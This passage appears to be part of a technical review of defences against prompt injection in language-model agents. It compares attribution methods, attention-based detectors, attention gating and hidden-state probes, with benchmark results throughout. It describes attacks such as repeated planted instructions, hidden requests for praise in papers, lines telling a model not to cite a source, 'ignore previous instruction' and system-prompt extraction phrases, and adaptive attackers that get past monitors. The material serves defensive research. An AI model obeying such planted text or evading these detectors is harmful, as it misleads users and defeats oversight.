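| Drop when removed | 0 | 1 |
| Probability with this passage alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value comes from game theory. One adds the passages in a random order, notes how much the probability $v$ rises when passage $i$ arrives, and averages over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is a set of passages already present and $n$ is the total number of passages. The Shapley value finds the passages in both cases but does not distinguish between the cases. It also takes a lot of compute, because even estimating it from a few random orders requires a run for every passage in each order.

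ContextCite's random deletions help with two redundant passages but less with several. If an attacker plants five copies of an instruction, one copy affects the answer only when the other four are deleted. This happens in 1 of 16 random deletions, or an average of two in 32 runs.

### Searching a long context

TracLLM uses Shapley values but limits how many it must compute. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, for example, it works like this:

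1. Divide the passages into a few groups, at most ten.
2. Score each group as if it were a single passage.
3. Keep the five best groups and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half, and repeat until every group is one passage.

Many of the increases that go into a Shapley value are close to zero. For instance, the sentence about Bob and Charlie adds little if it is added before the one about Alice. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest 20% of the increases. It also scores each group by removing it and by using it alone, and takes the highest of the three scores.

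Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) returned to attention weights in *AttnTrace*. They had noticed that attention to a passage concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops, which they suspect gather information from the preceding sentence. AttnTrace therefore averages the weights of only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention from the response.

The second change deals with redundancy. Several copies of an instruction have similar keys, so the softmax splits attention among them and each gets a smaller share. AttnTrace computes the scores on a random 40% of the passages and averages them over 30 such samples. With five copies in the context, a sample contains two on average, so each gets a larger share of the attention.

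The next table compares the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. To test planted instructions, the researchers inserted one command five times into documents of about 11,000 words, which they cut into 100-word passages. To test false documents, they put five false documents among 50 search results. Each method named five passages. Precision is the share of these that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that the method named. The two are equal for false documents because there were five to find and each method named five.

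| Method | Planted instructions: precision | Recall | Seconds | False documents: precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |
| Use each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 | 0.77 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.75 | 146 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
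| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 3 | 0.66 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 | 0.95 | 8 |

Removing one passage at a time fails almost completely, as the *Andor* example would suggest. AT2 does better than average attention on planted instructions but worse on false documents, which is consistent with the concern that its coefficients may not transfer. No method could reach a recall of 1 on planted instructions, because some copies spanned two passages and each method could select only five passages.

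Testing each passage alone traced planted instructions as well as TracLLM did, with about a hundredth of the computation, partly because each copy of the instruction was enough to produce the output by itself. Wang and colleagues then split an attack on GPT-4o-mini into two parts, one giving Bob's favourite phrase and the other telling the model to output it. Testing each passage alone found 14% of the malicious text, compared with 95% for TracLLM. AttnTrace did about as well as TracLLM in a similar test on Llama.

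An alternative that requires less computation is to ask the model which passages it used, but an attacker can interfere with the answer. When asked for citations, GPT-4o identified 60% of the passages with planted instructions. This fell to 36% when the planted text also included an instruction not to cite the passage.

AttnTrace needs a model's attention weights, which companies do not release for closed models. Wang and colleagues therefore took answers from closed models and ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same context and answer to get attention weights. With these, AttnTrace found 92% of the malicious passages behind GPT-5's answers, and removing the five passages it identified cut the attack's success rate from 60% to 0%. In another test, GPT-4o-mini reviewed an 18,350-word scientific paper that contained a hidden request for praise. AttnTrace ranked the passage with the request first, in 36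 seconds.

These results are useful to an investigator, but they show which passages Llama reads when it processes GPT-5's answer, not the route information took through GPT-5. The planted instructions in the main tests also contained the wrong answer word for word, which gives any such method an easy match. These tests don't cover sentences that make a summary leave something out, where there would be no matching words to find.

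### Influence through the model's own words

A passage can also affect a statement indirectly, through text the model has already written. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that states a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The second statement follows from the first, so deleting the source passage but keeping the first statement may not make the second any less likely. Similarly, a planted sentence could shape the opening of a summary, and the rest would follow from that opening. Scoring the whole summary would include this indirect effect but would not show which statements it reached.

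Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, trace such chains through the text that a model writes before its answer. Their method, FlowTracer, treats each token as a node and uses the average attention weight between two tokens, $W_{ik}$, as the strength of the connection from $i$ to a later token $k$. It first works backwards to find how much of each token's influence can reach the answer:

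$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k)$$

For the answer, $h$ is 1. The share of token $i$'s influence that goes through $k$ is $W_{ik}\,h(k)/h(i)$, and these shares add up to 1. Connections that don't lead to the answer are excluded. FlowTracer then sends one unit of flow from the question to the answer and records how much passes through each token.

The table applies the first step to invented weights for a planted sentence and the last sentence of a three-sentence summary. It treats each sentence as one node and ignores connections between the first two summary sentences.

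| Route to the last sentence | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.06 | 20% |
| Through the first sentence | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 67% |
| Through the second sentence | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 13% |

Deleting the planted sentence but keeping the first two sentences of the summary unchanged would test only the direct route.

Dong and colleagues tested the flow on school mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. They blocked attention to 20% of the tokens in the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked the tokens with the most flow, 29.5% when they blocked random tokens and 14.9% when they blocked those with the least. This gives the ranking some causal support, but many of the high-flow tokens were punctuation marks, line breaks and repeated symbols. Some of these may act as attention sinks, and blocking a sink can damage a model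 whatever information it carries. A comparison with random punctuation would show better than one with random tokens whether answers changed because the model lost information or because it lost attention sinks.

FlowTracer also has the same weakness as attention rollout, since it multiplies attention weights and ignores what the heads copy. Dong and colleagues built it to decide which tokens to reward in training, and it assumes that the answer is in one identifiable place. A summary has no such place, so tracing one would require another way to define the target.

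### Masking the user's request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent is following a planted instruction by removing the user's request and leaving the suspicious text in place. Agents are models that act through tools, for example by sending an email or making a payment. An agent's next action normally depends on the user's request, but if a planted instruction has taken over, the agent should take much the same action without that request.

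At each step, MELON runs the agent a second time with everything the tools have returned so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. It stores the tool calls from these masked runs and compares them with the calls in the original run. If an original call is similar enough to a stored one, MELON stops the agent before the call goes through. It keeps the earlier calls because the masked run often turns to the planted task at once, while the original run may finish part of the user's task first.

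MELON raises an alarm only when tool calls in the original and masked runs match. A call in the masked run alone shows that the text contains an instruction the agent could follow, but the agent may have ignored it in the original run. Zhu and colleagues require the match so that MELON doesn't interrupt an agent that is resisting the attack.

On AgentDojo, a collection of 629 attacks on simulated agents, MELON cut the attacks' average success rate from 16.1% to 0.2% for GPT-4o and from 28.5% to 1.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. The second run roughly doubles the cost of calling the model, but it can happen in parallel, so it adds little delay. MELON also reduced the share of users' tasks that GPT-4o completed. Without any attack, the share fell from 80% to 68%. Under the most successful attack, it fell from 54% to 33%, partly because an alarm ends the whole task.

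MELON raised false alarms on 9.3% of harmless tasks. In all nine cases, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider these real security risks, since nobody had checked the instructions. But the user had authorised the agent to follow them, and the masked run removes that authorisation. A matching call shows that the retrieved text was enough to produce the action, but not that the request was irrelevant. The request may have led to the same action, just as either of two redundant passages can produce the same answer.

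The comparison also covers only tool calls. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON, and 73% of them worked through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. A summary that leaves out a price increase would get past MELON in the same way. Comparing the two runs' text instead would not easily solve this, because a masked run that summarises the email should produce much the same summary whether or not anyone has tampered with the email.

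## Detecting injected instructions from shifts in attention

MELON needs a second run of the model, but other detectors use only the run that produces the answer. They measure how attention heads divide their weight between the user's request and the email, on the theory that a planted instruction draws weight away from the request.

### AUROC

Researchers usually compare these detectors by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless input, with ties counting as half:

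$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{attack}} > s_{\text{harmless}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{attack}} = s_{\text{harmless}})$$

Suppose a detector gives three emails with planted instructions suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless emails scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The attack has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of an attack and a harmless email, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank harmless inputs as more suspicious than attacks.

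AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks inputs, so researchers can calculate it without choosing a score threshold for alarms, but anyone who deploys the detector has to choose one. AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare attacks are, although this largely determines what fraction of alarms are false.

### Attention Tracker

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, noticed that when a prompt contains an injected instruction, certain heads move their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. They call this the distraction effect. It was stronger for types of attack that succeeded more often. Their detector uses it as follows:

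1. Run the model on the instruction and the data, and record every head's attention weights from the last input token, where the model predicts the first token of its answer.
2. For each head $h$, add up the weight on the instruction, $A_h(I)$, and the weight on the data, $A_h(D)$.
3. Calculate the head's focus score, which is the instruction's share of the two:

$$F_h = \frac{A_h(I)}{A_h(I) + A_h(D)}$$

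4. Average the focus scores of a few heads selected in advance, and raise an alarm if the average is below a threshold.

For example, suppose a head puts 0.30 of its weight on the user's request and 0.10 on a harmless email. The other 0.60 goes to the start token and other formatting tokens. The focus score is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. When the email contains a planted instruction, the same head puts 0.12 on the request and 0.36 on the email, and its focus score falls to 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the two cases.

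The Attention Tracker paper describes the score as the weight on the instruction alone, but *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) notes that the published code uses a ratio, the weight on the instruction divided by the combined weight on the instruction and the data. The difference matters because of attention sinks. If the start token took 0.92 of the head's weight, leaving 0.06 for the request and 0.02 for the email, the weight on the request would be even lower than in the attack, but the ratio would still be 0.75.

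To select the heads, Hung and colleagues used an artificial task. GPT-4 wrote 30 random sentences to serve as harmless data, and the instruction was to say a random word. For the attacks, they added "Ignore previous instruction and say …" to the same sentences. They kept a head if

$$(\mu_{\text{harmless}} - k\,\sigma_{\text{harmless}}) - (\mu_{\text{attack}} + k\,\sigma_{\text{attack}}) > 0$$

where $\mu$ is the head's average score, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $k$ is 4. A head with averages of 0.75 and 0.25 passes if both standard deviations are 0.05, since 0.55 is greater than 0.45. It fails if they are 0.08, since 0.43 is less than 0.57.

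In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3% of heads passed, or around three of 1,024. These heads detected attacks better than all heads together did, with an AUROC of 0.986 compared with 0.821 on a collection of short prompts from the company deepset. A stricter rule with $k = 5$ lowered the AUROC to 0.869. Since $k = 4$ gave the best result on this collection, the score there may be slightly inflated.

Hung and colleagues tested five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Detection with the focus score had an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark that combines ordinary language tasks with injected ones, and between 0.97 and 0.99 on the deepset prompts. Prompt-Guard, a separate classifier that Meta trained on many known attacks, reached 0.97 and 0.75, respectively. Asking the model whether a prompt was safe gave AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.92. Hung and colleagues also reported that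 longer data lowered the focus score only slightly, and that the same heads showed the distraction effect across different prompt collections.

Attention Tracker did less well in an independent test. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, ran it with Llama 3 on 5,000 prompts with injections and 5,000 without. It missed 19.5% of the injections and raised false alarms on 14.0% of the harmless prompts. At those rates, if ten of 10,000 emails contained planted instructions, it would catch about eight of them and raise about 1,400 false alarms.

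Zhong and colleagues did much better with their own detector, Rennervate, which classifies each input token separately. It uses the attention that the token receives, in every head, from up to 32 tokens of the response, and a small network learns which heads and response tokens to weight most heavily. If more than five tokens in a row look injected, Rennervate flags the text, and it can also delete those tokens. With Llama 3, it classified 99.4% of the prompts correctly, and deleting the suspicious tokens cut the attacks' success rate from 60.8% to 0.2%. But Rennervate was trained on 100,000 examples built much like the test prompts, whereas Attention Tracker used only its 30 sentences. Rennervate also can't run until the model has started to answer.

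### From short prompts to agents

Much of an agent's input is tool output, such as a list of bank transactions or a long series of messages, so it looks very different from a short prompt. Kawasaki and Lee tested whether heads selected on the artificial sentences still worked on this kind of input. They treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool's output as the data. They used the same five models and corrected an error in the original code that could shift the boundary between instruction and data by one token.

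On the short deepset prompts, the average AUROC was 0.97, close to the original result. On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues used for MELON, it was 0.57, only slightly better than guessing. Individual models ranged from 0.39 for Qwen2 1.5B to 0.83 for Gemma 2 9B.

The length of the tool outputs is probably part of the reason. In Llama 3, the focus scores of harmless and attacked AgentDojo inputs largely overlapped, and both were much longer than the deepset prompts. A long harmless text can lower the focus score by itself, because its tokens reduce the share of attention that goes to the request. Suppose the tokens of the user's request contribute 30 to the sum in the softmax, and every 100 tokens of data contribute 2. With 500 tokens of data, the focus score is 30/(30 + 10) = 0.75. With 4,500 tokens, it is 30/(30 + 90) = 0.25, the same as under attack in the earlier example.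 The original finding that length hardly matters came from much shorter texts.

Under attack, some heads focus more on the user's instruction rather than less. Kawasaki and Lee found that in Qwen2 1.5B, the average focus score rose under attack in 41.7% of heads on AgentDojo. The selection rule accepts only heads whose focus falls, so it discards all of these heads, however reliable they are. The rule excludes few heads for this reason on the deepset prompts, where nearly all heads shift away from the instruction.

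### Weighting every head

Kawasaki and Lee therefore developed AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each one a weight. It is a form of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two groups. Apart from an adjustment that limits extreme weights, the formulas are

$$w_h = \frac{\mu_{h,\text{attack}} - \mu_{h,\text{harmless}}}{\sigma^2_{h,\text{attack}} + \sigma^2_{h,\text{harmless}}} \qquad\qquad g = \sum_h w_h F_h$$

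A higher $g$ means the input is more suspicious. A head's weight is negative if its focus on the instruction falls during an attack and positive if that focus rises.

Suppose one head's mean focus score falls from 0.70 to 0.60 under attack, another's rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and all variances are 0.01. Attention Tracker's rule would exclude both heads. Averaging the two heads' scores wouldn't help either, since the average is 0.55 with or without an attack. AttnDA gives the heads weights of −5 and +5, so $g$ is −1.5 for a typical harmless input and −0.5 for a typical attack.

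The table compares the two methods by their average AUROC over the five models. InjecAgent contains attacks on agents that use tools. LLMail-Inject contains attacks that competitors in a public challenge wrote against a simulated email assistant.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, artificial sentences | AttnDA, artificial sentences | Attention Tracker, same kind of data | AttnDA, same kind of data |
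|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

On AgentDojo, selecting new heads barely helped Attention Tracker, while AttnDA improved to an AUROC of 0.94. But AttnDA needed examples from AgentDojo to do this, and scored only 0.62 to 0.65 there when it learned its weights from one of the other three collections. In Qwen2 1.5B, the weights it learned from AgentDojo were also very different from those it learned from other data, with cosine similarities of 0.06 to 0.17, where 1 means the same pattern. This suggests that different heads carry the signal in long agent inputs.

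The results on LLMail-Inject look encouraging for an email assistant, but the harmless emails in that test are artificial. The challenge collected only attacks, so Kawasaki and Lee made the harmless emails by having GPT-4o-mini remove the injected text from each attack. The harmless version is therefore usually shorter than the attack, which would give an advantage to a detector that responds to length.

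Kawasaki and Lee also trained a classifier on the top layer's hidden state at the last position. It scored 0.91 on AgentDojo when trained on AgentDojo. When the training and test data came from different collections, it averaged only 0.58, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for AttnDA. They suggest that hidden states contain more detail about particular words, which makes it easier for a classifier to learn patterns that don't carry over to other data. However, they tried only the top layer, and a middle layer might do better.

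Reading attention takes more memory than reading hidden states. For an input of 2,048 tokens, reading attention raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB, compared with 2.2 GB for the hidden-state classifier. The software stored the attention weights between every pair of positions, about 4.2 million per head. Both detectors use only the 2,048 weights from the last position, so a more efficient program could avoid most of the extra memory use.

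The main weakness of the AgentDojo results is the small sample. Memory limits restricted Kawasaki and Lee to two of the benchmark's settings, banking and the messaging service Slack, with 51 cases in total for training and testing. The 95% interval for AttnDA's result of 0.94 is 0.84 to 1.00, which covers only the uncertainty from the test cases. The gap between AttnDA and Attention Tracker, at 0.62, is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The individual head weights are even less certain, because the direction of the effect in about a quarter of Qwen2's heads often changed when the researchers resampled the training cases.

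### Instructions that fit the task

A harmless email can contain instructions too, such as "see the attached price list" or "reply by Friday". A detector that responds to any instruction will raise false alarms on such emails. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts inputs into three classes: inputs with an instruction that conflicts with the user's task, inputs with an instruction that fits it, and inputs with no instruction.

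In one of their examples, an assistant looks up promotions on the shopping site Shopee. A tool returns the text "Shopee offers 20% off on fashion items", followed by some conditions. The version with a fitting instruction also includes advice for the user to check product pages for discount codes. The conflicting version instead includes a request for the assistant to reveal which expensive items people nearby have put on their wishlists.

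AlignSentinel measures attention from each token of the tool's output back to each token of the user's request. Each pair of tokens has a list of attention weights, one per head, so a 500-token output and a 20-token request produce 10,000 lists. One version, Avg-first, averages the lists into a single list and passes it to a small neural network. The other, Enc-first, passes each list through part of the network before averaging, so that a few unusual pairs are less likely to disappear in the average. Both versions need the request to come before the tool's output, because tokens can attend only to earlier tokens.

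To train and test the detector, Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write examples for 80 simulated agents in eight areas, including coding, shopping and messaging. Each agent had about 400 tool outputs, half of them with conflicting instructions. They trained the detector on eight agents in each area and tested it on the other two.

With Qwen3-8B, Enc-first missed no more than 1% of the conflicting instructions in any area and raised almost no false alarms. Attention Tracker missed 1% to 49% and raised false alarms on 1% to 15% of the other inputs. The comparison favours AlignSentinel because it was trained on thousands of examples in the same style. But Enc-first also worked on data from other sources. On Open-Prompt-Injection, it missed at most 5% of attacks and raised false alarms on at most 6% of harmless inputs across three models. Avg-first raised false alarms on 15% of them with Llama 3.1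 8B.

The third class seems to add little. When Jia and colleagues trained Avg-first with only two classes, conflicting instructions and everything else, error rates on tool outputs were at most 4% in every area, compared with 1% for the three-class version. The training examples probably matter more, because they include harmless instructions that the detector must learn to let through.

Jia and colleagues also let an attacker optimise the injected text against both the model and Avg-first. The detector then missed 5–8% of attacks, up from 0%, but the attacks' success rates against the undefended models fell from 41–49% to 17–20%. The attacker had only 50 optimisation steps per attack and might do better with more.

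### Changing attention instead of measuring it

If a planted instruction works by drawing attention, reducing that attention should stop it. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, built a defence on this idea. They give every token one of three labels: trusted for the system's instructions, the user's request and the model's own words, untrusted for tool outputs, and template for formatting tokens. Each head then learns a gate between 0 and 1 for every combination of labels at the reading position and the source:

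$$\alpha_{ij} \propto e^{s_{ij}} \cdot \sigma(g_{c_i c_j})$$

Here $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the two labels, $g$ is the number the head learns, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. The weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. A gate of 0 would have the same effect as an attention knockout.

In the earlier example, the head under attack put 0.12 of its weight on the request, 0.36 on the email and 0.52 on formatting tokens. A gate of 0.1 for the email and 1 for everything else reduces the email's 0.36 to 0.036. After rescaling, the request has 0.18, the email 0.05 and the formatting tokens 0.77. The focus score rises from 0.25 to 0.77, slightly above its value for the harmless email.

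Training changes only the gates. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and nine gates per head, for a total of 46,080 numbers. GPT-OSS-20B has 18,432, including extra gates for its built-in attention sinks. SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model to ignore injected instructions, adjusts 349 million numbers in the same Llama model. Shilov and colleagues trained the gates on SecAlign's data, in which each example pairs a preferred response that follows the user with a rejected one that follows the injection.

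The next table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which outside sources can also contain instructions that help with the task.

| Benchmark | Measure | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Successful attacks | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo | User tasks completed under attack | 36.2% | 63.9% | 52.4% |
| AgentDyn | Successful attacks | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
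| AgentDyn | User tasks completed under attack | 30.9% | 38.3% | 18.4% |

The gates stopped most attacks on both benchmarks, but the model completed far fewer tasks on AgentDyn, even without attacks (18.3%, down from 33.7%). This may be because the gates also made it ignore helpful instructions.

Heads of Security has a clearer advantage over SecAlign against attackers who adapt. Shilov and colleagues trained another language model with reinforcement learning to write injections that work against a particular target. The strongest of these attackers succeeded in 99% of cases against undefended Llama, 82% against SecAlign and 1% against Heads of Security. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 97%, 85% and 10%. An attacker with full access to GPT-OSS-20B could still break Heads of Security, but it needed about three times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate as it did against the undefended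 model or SecAlign.

These experiments are better evidence that attention matters than a detector's AUROC, because they change the attention and measure the effect on attacks. They also show that different heads need different treatment. In GPT-OSS-20B, Shilov and colleagues tried one fixed gate for all heads, which cut the weight on tool outputs to about a tenth of normal before rescaling. On AgentDojo, 1.5% of attacks succeeded and the model completed 50.8% of tasks under attack. With learned gates, 1.1% of attacks succeeded and the model completed 59.6% of tasks. A fixed gate that cut the weight to about 4% of normal stopped nearly all attacks, but the model then completed only 22.6% of tasks.

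Most heads learned to shift attention away from untrusted text, but a minority learned to shift attention towards it. Shilov and colleagues suspected that this minority helps the model recognise attacks, so they asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and point out any injected instructions. The model pointed out 11% of them without gates, 28% with only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text, and 3% with all the gates on. The full defence may therefore make the model less likely to follow an injected instruction, but also less likely to warn the user about it.

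### Access and boundaries

All of these methods need access to a model's internals, so usually only the developer can use them on a closed model, as Hung and colleagues acknowledge. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, consider such access realistic for a company that runs an open-weight model itself. The method also has to suit the architecture. Some newer models use linear attention in some or all of their layers. Linear attention produces no separate weight for each earlier token, so those layers have no such weights for a focus score to measure or a gate to change.

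Most of the methods also need to be told where trusted text ends and untrusted text begins. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which trains probes on the same attention ratio as Attention Tracker, states this as an assumption. Rennervate is a partial exception because it finds the injected tokens itself, but it still needs to be told which text to search. An application that fetches an email through a tool can automatically label it as untrusted. But if the user pastes the email into their own message, the application may label the whole message as trusted. Attention to a sentence planted in the email would then raise the focus score, and Heads of Security would treat that sentence as part of the request.

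Even a correct boundary doesn't determine which instructions the model should follow. Shilov and colleagues note that some tasks require instructions from outside, such as the steps for installing software. Labels can also stop reflecting where information came from. Because Heads of Security treats the model's own words as trusted, a planted instruction that the model repeats while working through an email could influence later words without passing through the gates for untrusted text. Attention Tracker could miss an instruction that reaches the last position through a relay position, because it measures only direct attention, and attention weights don't show what a head copies.

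## Whether an injection is present and whether it takes effect

An assistant can read an email with a planted instruction, ignore the instruction and write a good summary. A detector that flags the email correctly identifies the injection, even though the model didn't follow it. Most of the tests in the previous section count every input with an injection as an attack, whatever the model did with it, so they can't distinguish injections that influenced the model from those that were merely present.

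Separating whether an injection is present from whether it takes effect also gives a direct test of whether routing signals add anything to representation signals. To follow a planted instruction, the model has to move information from the planted text to the answer, so a measure of routing should perform best on attacks that succeed.

### Five methods on the same attacks

Gupta and Tembey made this comparison on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls. Every prompt was a single user message with a trusted task, such as summarising a document, followed by external content. GPT-5.6-luna judged twice whether each answer followed the planted instruction, and again if the first two judgments disagreed or were uncertain. Quoting the instruction or warning about it did not count as following it. Qwen followed 800 of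 the attacks and Gemma followed 569.

The researchers then scored every prompt with five methods, none of which had been trained on these outcomes. One method, Attention Tracker, measures how far the attention of selected heads shifts from the user's request to the external content, and the other four use hidden states.

In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier to detect injections from the state at the last token of the input. They used 20,000 training texts, half of them with an inserted instruction. They reasoned that a model trained to follow instructions must represent whether a text contains one. In their own tests, the classifier missed 1.4% of injections and wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless texts.

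The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates a state into words. For each layer $\ell$, it uses the average effect of a small change in a state on the top layer's states at the same position and later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranking of words for concepts the model could go on to express. Anthropic, which developed the lens, reports that once "France" is active in this way, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Gupta and Tembey looked in these rankings for words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud", and trained a small classifier on how often these words appeared and how high they ranked. The classifier also uses the first 20 tokens of the response, so unlike the other methods, it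 can't stop a response before it begins.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes to measure which source a model attributes a text to. Chat models receive text between tags that mark it as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. The researchers put the same web texts inside each kind of tag, so the probes could learn only how the tags change the model's internal states. A token's "Userness" is the probability that a probe assigns to "user" for that token. Gupta and Tembey instead measured how much the external content resembled system instructions.

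The last method is an exposure probe. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the agent did next. The probes used the agent's hidden state just before it starts to reply. In eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the best layer's probe had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98 on tasks, attacks and system instructions all absent from its training data.

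### Successful and failed attacks

The table shows how well each method separated the two groups of attacks from the same 1,000 harmless prompts, measured by AUROC.

| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
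| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker, the exposure probe and the role probe detected successful attacks better than failed ones in both models, while PIShield and the J-lens did better on failed ones. Combining all the attacks hides this difference. On Qwen, for example, Attention Tracker and PIShield had nearly the same overall AUROC (0.794 and 0.793).

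Gupta and Tembey propose that a model that recognises an attack is better able to resist it. Signals of recognition would then be strongest when attacks fail. Signals of influence would be strongest when attacks succeed, because the model has to draw on the planted text to obey it.

Two of the examples fit this reading. In one, meeting notes contained a demand to ignore all rules and reveal the system prompt, and Qwen refused the demand but offered to summarise the meeting. In the other, an "internal note" in a support ticket asked for administrator web addresses instead of a summary, and Qwen made up plausible ones. But both also fit a simpler explanation, that PIShield responds to blatant wording and blatant attacks fail more often.

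PIShield had by far the best overall AUROC on Gemma, at 0.935 compared with 0.707 for Attention Tracker, so the results in the table don't support using attention to block every injection. Each figure compares attacks with harmless prompts, so the table doesn't directly show how well any method could pick out the successful attacks among all the attacks.

### Predicting success from attention

Qin and colleagues measured this with BASIS, a defence that reads attention from the last input token. It calculates the same ratio as Attention Tracker, the focus score $F_h$, but for every head $h$. Two linear probes then combine the ratios from all heads, each with its own weights:

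$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_h w_h F_h + b\Big)$$

The existence probe learns to separate inputs with an injection from clean ones. The breach probe learns only from attacks, and separates those the model followed from those it resisted. Its training labels come from running the model on each attack and checking the answer with fixed rules for each task. Once trained, both probes work before the model writes anything.

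Qin and colleagues tested six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. The existence probe and Attention Tracker both detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000. However, the existence probe's score separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe.

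The same attention ratios can therefore show either that an injection is present or that it succeeded, depending on the labels and the heads that the probe learns to use. In Qwen3-8B, the existence probe used about 10 heads for each task, while the breach probe typically used 100 to 300. When Mistral-Nemo summarised texts, the heads for presence were mostly in the early layers and those for success were mainly in the middle and late layers. The perfect scores for detecting presence may not carry over to agents, since Attention Tracker did much worse on long tool outputs.

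Predicting success matters because most detectors lead to a refusal whenever they find an injection. An attacker could then stop an assistant from summarising an email just by planting an instruction that the assistant would have ignored. BASIS refuses only if both probes exceed their thresholds:

$$p_{\text{exist}} > \tau_{\text{exist}} \quad\text{and}\quad p_{\text{breach}} > \tau_{\text{breach}}$$

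The next table shows results for 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B during sentiment classification, with three versions of the trusted instruction.

| Trusted instruction | Attacks the model resisted | Of these, refused with the existence probe alone | Of these, refused with both probes | All attacks that still succeeded with both probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 322 | 100% | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| Delimiters around the data | 457 | 100% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
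| Task repeated, with explicit safety rules | 500 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the basic instruction, using the existence probe alone would mean refusing all 322 inputs that the model could have handled safely. Using both probes reduces that to about 40 but lets through 8 of the 178 successful attacks. With the strongest instruction, the model resisted every attack, so every refusal would have been unnecessary.

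Averaged over all tasks and models, BASIS caught 93.2% of the successful attacks and refused 18.4% of those the models would have resisted. A single probe trained to predict success on clean inputs and attacks together did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.949 among attacks, so most of the benefit comes from using labels that record whether an attack succeeded, and little comes from having two probes. Attackers who can optimise their text against the breach probe get more attacks past it.

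### Hidden states that track success

The exposure probe is the main problem for a simple split between routing and representation. Like PIShield, it is a linear classifier on the residual stream at the end of the prompt, and its training labels record only whether an injection is present. But like Attention Tracker, it did better on successful attacks. On Gemma, the exposure probe and Attention Tracker had similar scores on successful attacks, 0.855 and 0.887, with overlapping 95% intervals.

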